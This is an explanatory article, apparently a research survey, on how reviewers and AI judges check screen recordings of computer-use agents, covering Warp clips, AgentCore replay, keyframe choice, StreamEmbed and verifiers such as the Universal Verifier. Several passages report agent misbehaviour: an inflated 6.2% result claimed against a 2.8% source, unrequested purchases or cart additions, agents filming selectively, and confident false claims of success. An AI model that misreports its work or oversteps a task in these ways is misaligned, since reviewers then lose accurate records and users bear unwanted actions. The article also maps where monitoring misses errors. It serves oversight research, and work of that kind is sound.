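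Scrolling breaks this method because it moves content to different rows. If the quantity is in row 300 of the first screenshot and row 180 of the second, the software compares it with an unrelated part of the page. The software then highlights most of the text, and the reviewer can't tell which highlights matter.

The remedy is to line up the images before subtracting:

D(x, y) = |S₂(x, y) − S₁(x, y + 120)|

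The software now compares row 180 with row 300, so the unchanged text cancels out and the digit and box stand out again. This works for the top 600 rows of the second screenshot. The bottom 120 rows were not visible before, so the software has nothing to compare them with and should label them as new. It can get the scroll distance from a log of the page's scroll position, or try different distances and keep the one that leaves the fewest differences. Alternating the aligned images would also make the changes flash again.

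A single distance doesn't always align the whole page. A menu bar may stay fixed at the top while the rest of the page scrolls, or ticking the insurance box may open a paragraph of terms that pushes down everything below it. The software would then have to align each part of the page separately. If a completely different page opens, there is little to align.

If the recorder also saved the accessibility tree or an unmasked DOM log, the software could compare the controls by name and ignore their positions:

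- Quantity: 1 → 2
- Cancellation insurance: not ticked → ticked

This is close to the table that worked well on the naval display, because it shows what changed as well as where. It might also include the total below the visible area. But it would miss anything the tree or log left out, such as a payment form in a frame from another site, so the reviewer would still need the screenshots.

### Missed, or seen and accepted

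A reviewer who approves this checkout may have missed the tick, or may have seen it and decided that the insurance was harmless. Similarly, one Magentic-UI participant noticed that a recipe was missing and accepted the list anyway.

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested agents on manipulative web designs, such as boxes ticked in advance. They recorded separately whether an agent's reasoning mentioned the manipulation and whether the agent avoided it. Agents sometimes recognised the manipulation but carried on to finish the task. Tang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people also fell for designs they had recognised. Having a person supervise the agent helped to avoid the manipulation but narrowed the person's attention.

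Highlighting the tick helps only a reviewer who missed it. A reviewer who saw it and thought it was fine needs to see the user's instructions beside it, including any spending limit or rule that optional extras require approval.

A company can't tell from an approval alone which of these happened. It could ask reviewers to list what changed, but reviewers who expect the question will look for changes and do better than usual. Beck and colleagues gave each person only one unexpected change for this reason. A company could similarly ask without warning, after the reviewer has given a verdict.

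Even then, the answers need careful reading. Simons and Ambinder cite experiments in which people missed a change but later recognised both the old and the new object more often than chance would predict. They remembered something of both objects but had failed to compare them. A reviewer might therefore remember that the insurance box was ticked without having noticed that it was empty one screenshot earlier.

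## Warp and AgentCore: cutting and indexing long recordings

Comparing screenshots closely is slow, and a long session can contain hundreds of them. Warp, a company that makes a terminal program and AI coding agents, cuts recordings down to the parts where the agent is doing something, which saves reviewers time. Amazon's AgentCore Browser instead keeps the whole session and indexes it for the reviewer.

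### How Warp makes a clip

Coding agents often change things that people will see, such as the colour of a tab. Warp's *Testing with Computer Use and video recordings* describes how its agent can show that a change works by building the program, operating it in a sandbox (an isolated computer) and recording the result. A request such as "verify the fix works" usually leads the agent to make a video, even if the user doesn't ask for one. If the user has already approved computer use for the run, the agent starts recording without asking again. It then clicks and types in the program and stops the recording.

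Warp's software logs when each successful interaction began and ended, which actions it contained and where the pointer moved. After the recording stops, the software cuts footage of the agent planning, waiting for the network or doing nothing, and leaves the rest at normal speed.

The software also labels the agent's actions in the video. It names keyboard shortcuts such as Ctrl+C, which a viewer couldn't otherwise identify. It marks clicks with a ripple, drags with a trail and scrolls with their direction. For typing, it shows only the label "typing…" to avoid leaking sensitive text, although anything the agent types into an ordinary field should still be visible in the video.

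Some of what the viewer sees is therefore drawn onto the recording. According to Warp's *Changelog* (2026), a July update fixed click and drag marks that had appeared in the wrong place. Someone watching an earlier clip could have wrongly concluded that the agent had missed a button. Since August, the videos have also had a synthetic pointer that moves smoothly from one action to the next, whether or not the real pointer did.

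When the agent opens or updates a pull request (a proposed code change), it attaches the finished video and up to 10 screenshots for reviewers, according to Warp's *Screenshots and videos in pull requests*. By default, reviewers get private links, and Warp checks whether each viewer has access. A team can embed the images instead, but that publishes them at addresses anyone can open, which would be a mistake if they showed customers' data.

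### What a Warp clip leaves out

Warp probably cuts failed interactions, since the software tracks only successful ones and keeps only the periods of "real interaction". However, Warp doesn't define success. If it means only that the software carried out the click, which it may, then a click on a button that did nothing would stay in the clip, but an action that returned an error would disappear. If an agent's first two attempts to open a menu returned errors and the third worked, the reviewer might think the menu opened on the first try.

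An approach that the agent abandons is more likely to stay in the recording, because the individual actions still worked. For example, the agent might fill in half a form and then start again, but each click succeeded. But if someone cancels the conversation during a recording, Warp discards the recording, so a user who stops an agent because it is doing something alarming loses the video of it.

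The cut also removes anything that happened while the agent was waiting, such as the advertisement loading on the Forbes homepage before the click. With network waits cut out, a page that took 40 seconds to load would seem to open at once, and a reviewer deciding whether to accept a code change would want to know about the delay.

Warp limits each recording, before trimming, to 10 minutes and 1 GiB. When a recording reaches either limit, Warp stops capturing and finalises the video, so anything the agent does afterwards is missing. At the mean delay of 6.51 seconds that Xu measured between screenshot and action, 10 minutes is enough for at most 92 steps, even if the actions take no time. A reviewer might receive a three-minute clip of a task that continued for half an hour after recording stopped, and Warp doesn't mention any notice in the clip that footage is missing.

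The July 2026 version of Warp's instructions adds that Warp uploads the original video if the cutting or labelling fails. The reviewer then gets a fuller record than the processed video would give. Warp doesn't mention keeping the original when the processing works.

Warp considers bug reports one of the best uses for these clips because the video is "unambiguous". In one of its examples, a bug in its own terminal, pressing Ctrl+C with a block of output selected should have returned the user to the prompt, but the block stayed selected. A clip of this is strong evidence because one occurrence proves the bug exists. A clip of the same steps working after a fix is much weaker evidence, because the bug might still appear if the user selected the block another way.

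### Finding one wrong form in AgentCore

Suppose a school asks an agent to register 40 pupils for a museum workshop on Saturday, using the same web form for each. The agent's session lasts an hour. A parent then reports that their child's booking confirmation is for Sunday.

Someone at the school opens the finished session in the AWS console. Alongside the replay, AWS provides a separate panel for each part of the record. The search might go like this:

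1. The Pages panel lists each page with the period the agent spent on it. If every registration has its own web address, the reviewer can go straight to the right one. If all 40 share an address, the reviewer needs the list of actions.
2. The User Actions panel gives the time, method and details of each action. The reviewer looks for the child's name among the form entries and follows the "View recording" link to that moment.
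3. In the replay, the reviewer checks which day the form showed just before the agent clicked "Submit". The HTML may give the same answer as text.
4. The Network Events panel shows what the browser sent at that time and how the site responded. Two requests could mean that the site rejected the first attempt and the agent tried again.
5. The Console Logs panel may contain an error, for example from a script that failed and reset the date to Sunday.

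This could take a few minutes instead of an hour. It would show whether Sunday was on the form when the agent submitted it, but not why the agent chose it, because the model's reasoning is in the agent's own records. The other 39 registrations are still in the recording, so the reviewer can check whether the same thing happened to anyone else.

The search is quick because the parent supplied a name. Without a complaint, the reviewer would see 40 similar entries, each showing that the agent did something but not whether it did it correctly. The reviewer could still use the list to count submissions. If there are 39, a pupil is missing, and if there are 41, one may have two places. Counting submissions in a trimmed clip would be less reliable, because the cut might have removed one.

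AWS also offers sample code for a separate viewer. *Session replay programmatic examples* describes a timeline with markers for form entries, clicks and page changes. The viewer opens any session by its ID, directly from the customer's storage, and displays an error message if parts of the recording are missing. Without that message, a reviewer could mistake a gap in the recording for a period when the agent did nothing.

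*AgentGUI* gives some idea of how much a well-organised record helps. Eight people each answered questions about two agent runs, one in AgentGUI and one in the Hermes Dashboard, the agent's standard display. Both displays contained the same kinds of information, but AgentGUI sorted it into an activity feed, a timeline, a list of files and a console. With AgentGUI, participants took an average of 90 seconds per question and answered 93% correctly, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with the dashboard. One score of 50% with the dashboard accounts for part of the accuracy gap.

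To test whether chance could explain the results, the researchers considered every way of swapping the two displays' labels within participants. With eight participants, there are 2⁸ = 256 ways. Only six of them gave a difference in time at least as large as the real one (p = 0.023), and eight gave a difference in accuracy at least as large (p = 0.031).

These were general agent traces, not screen recordings. They contained the messages, commands and files left by agents that had trained an image classifier and rewritten a prompt for medical questions. The participants were also looking up facts, with guidance on where to find them, whereas people in the Magentic-UI studies had to judge whether an answer was right. In those studies, a better-organised display saved some time but didn't help people catch more wrong answers.

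### Tabs with separate clocks

An index is harder to use when a session has several tabs. BrowserOS neo, a browser made by BrowserOS, records what AI agents do in it and stores the recordings on the user's computer. Clicking a step in its timeline moves the replay to that action, much as in AgentCore, but each tab is a separate recording with its own starting point.

To compare two tabs, a reviewer has to convert their times:

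clock time = time the tab's recording started + time shown in the player

Suppose the agent reads pupils' names in one tab and fills in the museum's form in another. The recording of the list starts at 10:00:00 and that of the form at 10:01:55. At 10:02:10, the first recording is at 2:10 and the second is at 0:15. If the reviewer set both players to 2:10, they would see the form as it was almost two minutes after the list. They might conclude that the agent had copied the wrong name when it had moved on to the next pupil.

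Cloudflare's tabs also replay independently, and developers who want to switch between them in their own player have to build that feature. Upstash, another browser host, instead makes a single video that follows whichever tab is in front and marks each switch. This preserves the order of events but doesn't show changes in background tabs. Browserbase avoids both problems by recording one video per tab on a shared timeline.

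### Four ways to choose keyframes

Instead of watching video, a reviewer can look at keyframes, single frames that each represent a longer stretch of a recording. The simplest method is to take one at a fixed interval. If the software takes a frame every Δ seconds, the chance of catching an event that lasts d seconds is d/Δ, provided d is shorter than Δ. A two-second warning has a 40% chance of appearing in frames taken every five seconds, and a 20% chance in frames taken every ten. Fixed intervals also produce many nearly identical frames while the agent is thinking.

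Choosing frames by visual change avoids most of those duplicates, but a large change isn't necessarily an important one. *EvoVAU*, a system that answers questions about unusual events in videos, has a tool for finding brief events. As *EvoVAU* (2026) explains, the tool shrinks each frame to 160 by 90 grey pixels and calculates the average change from one frame to the next:

C = (1/14,400) × Σ |F₂(i) − F₁(i)|

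Here F₁ and F₂ are consecutive frames, and the sum runs over all 14,400 pixels. The tool selects the moment with the highest score, then up to two more, each at least three seconds from those already selected.

On a 1280-by-720 screen, each of the small pixels would cover an 8-by-8 square. The quantity on the checkout page in the earlier example, a digit 10 pixels wide and 16 high, would cover the area of 2.5 small pixels. For the same change in brightness, loading a new page could score more than 5,000 times as high as changing the quantity from 1 to 2. If the tool could choose only three moments, it would probably pick three page loads.

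Action-triggered capture takes frames around clicks and other inputs, so it should catch the change in quantity if the agent made it by clicking. *Work2Skill* (2026) describes a recorder that uses this method to turn people's work into instructions for agents. It takes frames around clicks, finished scrolls, keyboard shortcuts and window changes, and sometimes when the person pauses while typing. Single key presses don't trigger a frame.

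That recorder can miss changes that no action caused, such as a price refreshing by itself, although it has an option to capture warnings and errors. By default, it saves at most 64 keyframes per session, plus some exempt frames, such as those at the start and end. If it saves the maximum of two result frames per action, it could reach the limit after 32 actions and have few pictures of anything later.

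The timing of an action-triggered frame can also be slightly wrong. *T2T Technical Report* (2026), on turning video tutorials into training data for agents, warns that a menu often closes as soon as someone clicks an item in it, so a frame from the moment of the click may not show the menu. The remedy is to search backwards for the last frame in which the item is fully visible.

Question-driven selection picks frames that are relevant to the viewer's question. A second tool in *EvoVAU* searches captions of up to 300 stretches of video, takes up to four frames from each and transcribes the relevant words and numbers. A reviewer could use a similar tool to ask which day the agent chose. But a reviewer who didn't know the agent had bought cancellation insurance wouldn't ask about it, and a frame showing it might not be relevant to any other question.

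How frames are chosen may matter less when they are for an agent. Li and Shi compared frames chosen at fixed intervals, by pixel change, at random and by a model that recognises image content, and found similar accuracy with all four methods. The agent may have received enough extra frames for any method to catch what the tasks depended on. In *Bridging VideoQA and Video-Guided Agentic Tasks via Generalized Keyframe Extraction* (2026), models that followed software tutorials completed 72.0% of the work with a frame from every action and 74.4% with frames chosen for the task. Those models knew their task, but a reviewer looking for unexpected errors doesn't know which frames to ask for.

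### Searching 43 days of screenshots

An index can also cover many sessions. *StreamEmbed* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that lets people search a long history of screenshots with ordinary questions, such as "Which return date did I set for the JFK round-trip?" One intended use is checking what an agent did.

StreamEmbed turns the question and each screenshot into vectors, lists of numbers that represent their content. It then returns the screenshots whose vectors point in the direction most similar to the question's. The usual alternative is to extract the text from each screenshot and search that. Text extraction is faster than encoding the whole picture, but it loses details such as which option on a form was selected.

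Encoding a full screenshot took 2.3 seconds on a laptop's graphics processor, so StreamEmbed skips the parts that repeat. It divides the screenshot into blocks of 32 by 32 pixels and normally drops any block nearly identical to the one on its left or above it. This removes most of a blank background, but StreamEmbed keeps a few blank blocks so that the vector stays accurate. It then compares each remaining block with the version it last processed and reuses the earlier calculations if nothing has changed. It recalculates all the blocks it has kept at least once every ten screenshots.

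A block counts as changed if any pixel in it differs by more than 8 levels out of 255. This is much more sensitive than an average over the whole frame, so a new digit would trigger a new calculation. But a single vector still represents the entire screenshot, so two checkout pages that differ only in quantity would probably have very similar vectors.

For the agent part of their test, Ko and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol carry out 184 tasks on a computer set up for a fictional person. They used a model to split the tasks into 787 sub-tasks and spread these over a simulated 43-day calendar. They collected about 55,900 screenshots, one every five seconds, covering 78 hours. They also used recordings of two people at work.

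The researchers scored each method by recall at 10. For questions about one sub-task, this is the share of questions with at least one of the first ten results from the right sub-task. For a question that needs several sub-tasks, it is the share of those sub-tasks that appear in the first ten results. If the agent submitted a form in four sub-tasks and the results include two of them, the score is 50%.

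| Method | Agent | First person | Second person | Processing time per agent screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted text, best version | 53.2% | 78.6% | 78.7% | 0.69 seconds |
| StreamEmbed | 57.6% | 82.1% | 83.3% | 0.63 seconds |
| Full screenshots, same model | 58.2% | 83.4% | 84.5% | 2.34 seconds |
| Full screenshots, larger model | 61.9% | 84.0% | 85.0% | 5.16 seconds |

StreamEmbed was therefore almost as accurate as processing full screenshots with the same model and took about a quarter of the time. All the methods did much worse on the agent's history than on the people's. Ko and colleagues had trained the models in the table on the first person's recordings, but the smaller model scored about the same on the agent's history without that training (58.6%), so the training doesn't explain the gap. One possible reason is that many of the agent's sub-tasks came from the same longer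 task and looked alike.

A score of 57.6% is low for checking an agent's work, and the scoring is lenient. Any screenshot from the right sub-task counts as correct, and the average sub-task had 71 of them. A correct result might therefore show the right website several minutes before the agent entered the date. For questions that needed several sub-tasks, such as how many times something happened, the score was 39.0%, so a reviewer who searches for a second payment and finds nothing can't conclude that the agent paid only once.

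StreamEmbed needs modest computing resources. With a screenshot every five seconds, it would keep the graphics processor busy about 13% of the time, compared with 47% for full screenshots, and it would process the whole agent history in about 10 hours instead of 36. In a simulation of eight hours' use a day, a year's index needed 0.13 GB of memory, and searching a five-year index took about a tenth of a second. The complete vectors take up about another 8.6 GB of disk space per year, not counting the screenshots.

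### When the agent chooses what to film

StreamEmbed misses some relevant screenshots, but indexing leaves the recording intact, so a reviewer who doubts the results can search again or watch the session. Omissions are more serious when a recording is cut, because someone has already decided what the reviewer may need, and the reviewer can't check that decision unless the original still exists.

Part of that decision is built into Warp's software, which removes pauses according to fixed rules. The agent makes the rest when it chooses what to demonstrate and when to start and stop recording. When a user asks it to share captures outside a pull request, for example in Slack, the agent also chooses which ones are relevant.

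One of Warp's sample prompts asks for new tab groups to get different colours, starting over once the program has used them all. Suppose the agent records itself making four groups in different colours and stops before the colours run out. The clip is genuine, but it doesn't show whether the colours start over. In VeriCUA's terms, the implied claim that the clip covers everything important is only asserted.

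This can happen without deception, since an agent that has misunderstood the request will film the feature it thinks the user wanted. The main agent may not have seen the screen, because Warp has it delegate such work to a second agent, partly to keep screenshots out of the main agent's context. A pull request's description could then be based on the second agent's account of the test.

Argent, a tool that lets agents operate and record mobile apps, has the agent prepare the app before starting the recording, according to Software Mansion's *Screen recording*. The video therefore skips the login and menus, but the viewer wouldn't know if the agent had to change a setting or restart the app to make the feature work.

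*SmartSnap* (2025) goes further by training agents to gather a few screenshots that prove they completed a task, so that an AI judge has less to read. On AndroidLab, a test of phone tasks, this reduced the work of checking and raised the agents' success rate. The method makes sense for proving that a requested result exists, but the screenshots may leave out other things the agent did. If an agent buys a museum ticket and also an annual membership, screenshots chosen to prove that it bought the ticket need not show the membership.

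Recording the whole session with separate software would solve most of these problems, and the agent could still supply a short clip linked to the full recording. Where only a clip is available, reviewers can regain some control by specifying what to record. Warp suggests asking for screenshots before and after a change. For the tab groups, a reviewer could also ask the agent to start recording before it changes any settings and to keep adding groups until a colour repeats.

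## Universal Verifier and AgentHorizon: AI judges that read screenshots

Checking a full recording can take a person longer than playing it. For *AGENTHORIZON*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) built a test for AI judges out of recordings of people working in desktop programs. A contractor's reviewers checked 850 pairings of a task with a recording in 212.5 hours, or 15 minutes each. The researchers also made a video of every recording session, 166 hours in total. If that total covers the same 850 recordings, the average length is:

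166 × 60 ÷ 850 = 11.7 minutes

The 15 minutes covered only one pass, in which reviewers confirmed that a recording didn't satisfy an instruction and classified the mistake. With the other rounds of review, each recording took 3.15 hours, about 16 times its running time. The contractor reported that figure, which probably includes time spent discussing and correcting material as well as watching it.

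Labelling runs by real agents takes a similar effort. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *OSReward* that labelling 1,019 runs took roughly 800 hours, or about 47 minutes per run. Three people independently read every screenshot, action and piece of reasoning, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. Each person's reading of a run therefore took at most about 16 minutes on average.

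Storage is cheap by comparison. The 166 hours of video take up 11.1 GB, or about 67 MB an hour, which is about 11 times the average Dynatrace reports for DOM logs. Even so, a thousand hours would fit on an ordinary memory card. A company can easily afford to keep every session but not to have someone watch them all, so many developers now use AI judges instead.

### How the Universal Verifier reads a run

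The Universal Verifier is a judge for web tasks that Rosset and colleagues at Microsoft published in April 2026. It works only from the trajectory, whereas Sun and colleagues could also connect VeriCUA to the agent's machine. One of the Universal Verifier's test tasks was to find the best men's face wash according to *GQ* or *Men's Health* and buy it on Amazon.

A model first writes the requirements from the task alone, before it sees what the agent did. Here the agent had to identify the recommended product, find it on Amazon, and take the purchase as far as it could without spending the user's money. In early versions, the model wrote the requirements and scored the run in one step, and it tended to pick requirements the agent had already met.

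Early versions also added requirements that nobody had asked for. In one task, the agent had to find a concert on Eventbrite and songs by the performers on Spotify. The model added requirements for ticket information and for links to the event and the songs, so the run scored 5 out of 9 and failed. Without those requirements, it scored 5 out of 6 and passed. Rosset and colleagues credit better requirements with about half of the verifier's overall improvement.

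Some requirements apply only if the website makes them possible. If the user wants the price of a window seat on a direct flight, the agent shouldn't lose points when there is no direct flight. The verifier marks such requirements as conditional and later uses the screenshots to decide whether they count.

Next, a model scores every screenshot for its relevance to each requirement. In the face-wash run, screenshot 9 scored 10 for identifying the product and 0 for the purchase, while screenshot 13 scored the reverse. The verifier keeps the few highest-scoring screenshots for each requirement, preferring later ones when scores are tied. A judge that looked only at the last few screenshots could miss the page with the magazine's recommendation.

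The verifier then examines the chosen screenshots. It scores the requirements first from the agent's actions and claims, then again with the screenshots, which take precedence in any conflict. This exposed an agent that reported a 6.2% improvement in an image-captioning score when the research abstract it had opened gave 2.8%.

The verifier checks for unwanted side effects in a separate step, because nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do wrong. In one run, the user only wanted to compare shipping options for a coolant sensor, but the agent put the sensor in the shopping cart. Finally, the verifier decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

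All this requires many calls to a model. One typical run had 47 screenshots and three requirements:

3 + 47 + 10 + 5 = 65 calls

The verifier uses its first three calls to write and check the requirements and assign initial scores. It then makes one call for each screenshot, one more for each of the ten it examines closely, and five for the remaining steps. Many of these calls can run at the same time.

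### Fewer failures accepted

Earlier judges accepted too many failed runs. In AgentRewardBench, a 2025 test with 1,302 expert-labelled runs by web agents, every AI judge had a precision of 70% or less, meaning that at least 30% of the runs it accepted had failed. A newer judge, *SeekJudge* (2026), beat the rule-based check on that test by 9.5 points of F1, which combines precision with the share of successful runs the judge accepts.

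AgentRewardBench's human labels are also open to dispute. An expert working with Rosset and colleagues rechecked 30 runs that the benchmark's annotators had called successful and considered eight of them failures. In one, the agent had to pick the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it picked one with a phone screenshot. If a stricter judge had rejected that run, the rejection would have been scored as an error.

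Rosset and colleagues compared the Universal Verifier with two older judges, the WebVoyager judge and WebJudge. The WebVoyager judge reads the screenshots and the agent's final answer but not its full list of actions. WebJudge reads the actions and selects the screenshots that seem most relevant to the task as a whole.

They used two sets of runs by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft web agent. In-house experts labelled 140 runs, and outside annotators managed by Browserbase labelled another 106. The table gives each judge's false positives (failed runs it accepted) and false negatives (successful runs it rejected).

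| Judge and model | False positives, in-house set | False negatives, in-house set | False positives, Browserbase set | False negatives, Browserbase set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

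The Universal Verifier's false positive rates of 1% and 8% are by far the lowest, but this is partly due to GPT-5.2. Switching WebVoyager's judge to that model cut its false positive rate on the in-house set from 45% to 10%, closing about four-fifths of the gap to the Universal Verifier's 1%. The switch also produced many more false negatives, some of which the Universal Verifier avoided.

The 1% is also partly a result on development data, because Rosset and colleagues used the 140 in-house runs to develop the verifier, revising it over 32 experiments. The Browserbase set is a better test in that respect, but its annotators had already seen the Universal Verifier's verdicts when they gave the labels behind the 8%.

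The choice of judge can change how capable an agent appears. An agent using GPT-5 succeeded at 90.6% of WebVoyager's tasks according to the benchmark's own judge, but only 71.0% according to the Universal Verifier. The older judge was probably too lenient and the newer one too strict.

### Agreement beyond chance

The annotators for the Browserbase set first judged each run without seeing the verifier's verdict. Then they saw its scores and reasoning and could change their minds. Usually two people judged each run. The published rates for one run of the verifier imply these counts:

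| | Before seeing the verdict | After seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Both called the run a success | 11 | 11 |
| Only the verifier called it a success | 4 | 4 |
| Only the annotators called it a success | 18 | 6 |
| Both called it a failure | 73 | 85 |
| Agreement | 79% | 91% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.39 | 0.63 |

Agreement of 79% sounds good, but most of these runs had failed, and two judges who usually answer "failure" will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

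κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if two judges always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance would predict. Before seeing the verdicts, the annotators called 29 of the 106 runs successful and the verifier called 15 successful. If the two sets of answers were unrelated, the expected agreement would be:

(29 × 15 + 77 × 91) ÷ 106² = 66.2%

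The first product covers agreement on successes, and the second covers agreement on failures. Kappa is (0.792 − 0.662) ÷ (1 − 0.662), or about 0.39.

After they saw the verdicts, two annotators gave the same answer in 82.5% of cases, up from 79.6%, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, fell from 0.57 to 0.53. They called fewer runs successful than before, which raised the agreement expected by chance from about 53% to 63%.

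When annotators labeled without seeing the verifier's verdicts, it agreed with them less than they agreed with each other. Its kappa with them was 0.39, compared with 0.57 between annotators. Rosset and colleagues conclude that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. They compare its kappa of 0.58, an average over three runs, with a range of 0.53 to 0.57 between annotators, but the 0.58 uses labels people gave after seeing the verifier's verdicts.

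The verifier's low false positive rate holds up better, because it was also about 5% against the first labels. The false negative rate depends much more on which labels are used. The verifier rejected 62% of the runs that annotators first considered successful, compared with 35% of those they still considered successful afterwards.

This affects how much work the verifier would save. Suppose a company has 1,000 runs, of which 50 failed (an invented figure), and its staff spend 15 minutes checking each run the verifier rejects. With the Browserbase rates in the first table, the verifier would accept about four failed runs and reject 341 runs, which would take 85 hours to check. With the rates from the annotators' first labels, it would accept two or three failed runs and reject about 637 runs, which would take 159 hours. Checking all 1,000 runs would take 250 hours.

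### Why annotators changed their minds

After seeing the verifier's reasoning, annotators changed 34 (16.6%) of their outcome judgments. In 31 of those cases, they switched from success to failure, agreeing with the verifier. Rosset and colleagues take this as a sign that the verifier finds evidence people miss, but the annotators may simply have deferred to it.

One annotator's account supports the first explanation. The agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It set the right filters and sorted by price, and the annotator trusted the result because the method looked sound. The verifier identified a cheaper car visible in the filtered list. People in the Magentic-UI studies also accepted wrong answers because the agent's method seemed sensible.

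The direction of the changes doesn't help much in telling whether people were finding errors or deferring to the verifier. The verifier and the annotators initially disagreed on 22 runs, and only the annotators judged 18 of those successful. Most changes would therefore have gone from success to failure under either explanation.

How often the annotators deferred to the verifier is more informative. The number of runs that only the annotators called successful fell from 18 to 6, but the number that only the verifier called successful stayed at four. If the annotators had deferred blindly, both numbers should have fallen. A rejection usually identifies a fault that the annotator can look for, and the same annotator described rechecking the screenshots of another run. But four runs is a very small sample, and people may defer more readily to criticism than to praise.

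Some annotators may have changed their standards instead of noticing something new. In one run, the agent found the names of the neighbourhood maps the user wanted but left them out of its answer. The annotator first gave the agent credit for finding them, but the verifier's reasoning led the annotator to distinguish finding information from delivering it. That is a reasonable standard, but adopting it also raises the annotator's agreement with the verifier.

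Showing reviewers a machine's labels can raise their agreement with it without any new evidence. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), an audit of software that labels agents' behaviour, the reviewer could see the automatic labels and confirmed them all in one step for 67 of 90 runs. The researchers warn that this setup favours agreement. Two annotators also labelled 40 random runs without seeing any labels. On whether an agent had verified its work, the software's kappa was 0.28 with one annotator and −0.18 with the other. The annotators' kappa with each other was only 0.29, so people also found that question hard.

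The Porsche case is a real missed error, and there were probably others like it. To find out how many, Rosset and colleagues would have needed one group to look again without seeing a verdict and another to look again after seeing some deliberately wrong verdicts. A company can protect itself more simply by having reviewers record their own judgment before they open the verifier's, as the Browserbase annotators did.

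### The right work for the wrong instruction

Lù and colleagues avoided some of these arguments by constructing failures instead of collecting them. Annotators wrote pairs of similar instructions that differed in something important, and recorded themselves carrying out each one. A recording counts as a success when paired with its own instruction and as a failure when paired with the other, even though the annotator did competent work.

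In one such failure, the instruction was to make a logo with a triangular accent in two drawing programs, Inkscape and GIMP. The 115-step recording shows someone drawing a pentagon instead, recolouring it and exporting the image. Everything after the drawing follows the instruction, so a judge that checks only whether a logo exists would accept the result.

A judge needs the instruction and more than the final screenshot. When Lù and colleagues withheld the instruction, the model Qwen 3.6 27B called 98.9% of the recordings successful, whether or not they matched it. With the instruction and only the final screenshot, a judge scored 49.1%, about the same as guessing.

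The scores are balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct recordings the judge accepted and the share of mismatched ones it rejected. A judge that always gives the same answer scores 50%. The table covers the 528 harder pairings, which three other models had often misjudged. Judges with tools could choose which screenshots to open, while the others received the whole recording at once as small images.

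| Judge | How it read the recording | Correct recordings accepted | Mismatched recordings rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | With tools | 71.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | With tools | 65.6% | 89.7% | 77.7% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | All at once | 93.8% | 61.5% | 77.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | With tools | 76.7% | 75.4% | 76.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | With tools | 75.3% | 65.4% | 70.4% |
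| GPT-5.5 | All at once | 56.4% | 80.7% | 68.6% |

GPT-5.5 did best, at 80.9%, and reached 92.6% on the easier pairings. Like the Universal Verifier, it rejected about three in ten of the successes. Qwen 3.6 27B and Gemini 3.1 Pro had nearly the same balanced accuracy, but Qwen tended to accept failures while Gemini tended to reject successes. Someone choosing training examples might prefer Gemini because it lets in fewer bad ones, while a company short of reviewers might prefer Qwen despite the failures it accepts.

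Tools raised GPT-5.5's score by 12 points and lowered Qwen's by 7. GPT-5.5 opened an average of 12 screenshots per recording, although half of the recordings had at least 121 steps. Gemini opened 30 and did slightly worse, so opening more screenshots isn't enough to do better. GPT-5.5's review cost about 40 cents per recording, far less than paying a person for 15 minutes.

Lù and colleagues didn't measure how often independent reviewers agreed, so we don't know how well a person would do in those 15 minutes. The task wasn't easy for people, since reviewers had unresolved doubts about 327 of the 850 recordings that should have been successes. The researchers left those pairings out of the final test.

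### Side effects with the wrong name

The judges also had to classify the mistakes they found. A critical mistake means the main goal wasn't achieved. A misunderstanding is a plausible but wrong reading of the instruction that causes no outside harm. A bad side effect means the goal was achieved but something unwanted also happened, such as posting a project update to a channel that everyone in the organisation reads. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted a recording that showed this last mistake.

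Judges identified side effects least often. GPT-5.5 correctly named the most, at 24.1%, compared with 77.7% of critical mistakes and 72.9% of misunderstandings. Claude named 12.1% of the side effects and Gemini 7.3%.

A judge got credit only if it rejected the recording and chose the right category. Most of GPT-5.5's low score on side effects must come from choosing the wrong category rather than from accepting the recordings. On the harder pairings, it failed to reject only 30 of the 301 mismatched recordings. Even if all 30 had been side effects, it would have rejected 77 of the 107 in that set.

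The category still matters after the rejection. A misunderstood instruction may need only a small correction to a file, but a message to the whole organisation can't be unsent, and someone may have to apologise for it. A company that used the judge's categories to decide what to fix first would give many of these cases the wrong priority.

AgentHorizon's recordings are of people, so they don't show how well judges evaluate an agent that gets stuck in a loop or gradually drifts from the task. They also lack the confident final message in which an agent may report a success that never happened.

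### Agents that claim success

The runs in *OSReward* do contain such messages. Sun, Cheng and colleagues tested 27 AI judges, which normally saw the last five screenshots and the agent's reasoning and actions from the whole run. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, judged 89.7% of the runs correctly. On 284 hard cases its accuracy fell to 69.7%, a score that a judge could match by calling every run a failure.

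Across all the judges, wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections three to one, mainly, it seems, because judges relied more on the text than on the screen. Removing the reasoning and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points and changed 22.7% of verdicts. Varying the number of screenshots from one to 16 changed accuracy by only two or three points, with no clear trend.

The Universal Verifier's rule that screenshots override the agent's claims addresses this weakness, and probably helps explain why the verifier errs towards rejection. Its verdicts can still change between attempts. With identical prompts, its kappa on the in-house runs varied from 0.64 to 0.71. In *OSReward*, rerunning the same judge on the same material with some randomness in its output changed 6–9% of verdicts.

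*CUA-Universe* (2026), a newer paper on an environment for training agents in 16 applications, reports a much more favourable result. Three annotators, who did not see the judge's scores, rechecked 480 runs that the judge had accepted and 480 that it had rejected. They considered 475 of the accepted runs full successes and the other five partial successes, and found that 25 of the rejected runs had fully succeeded. Kappa was 0.94 after the researchers adjusted for how often the judge normally accepts a run.

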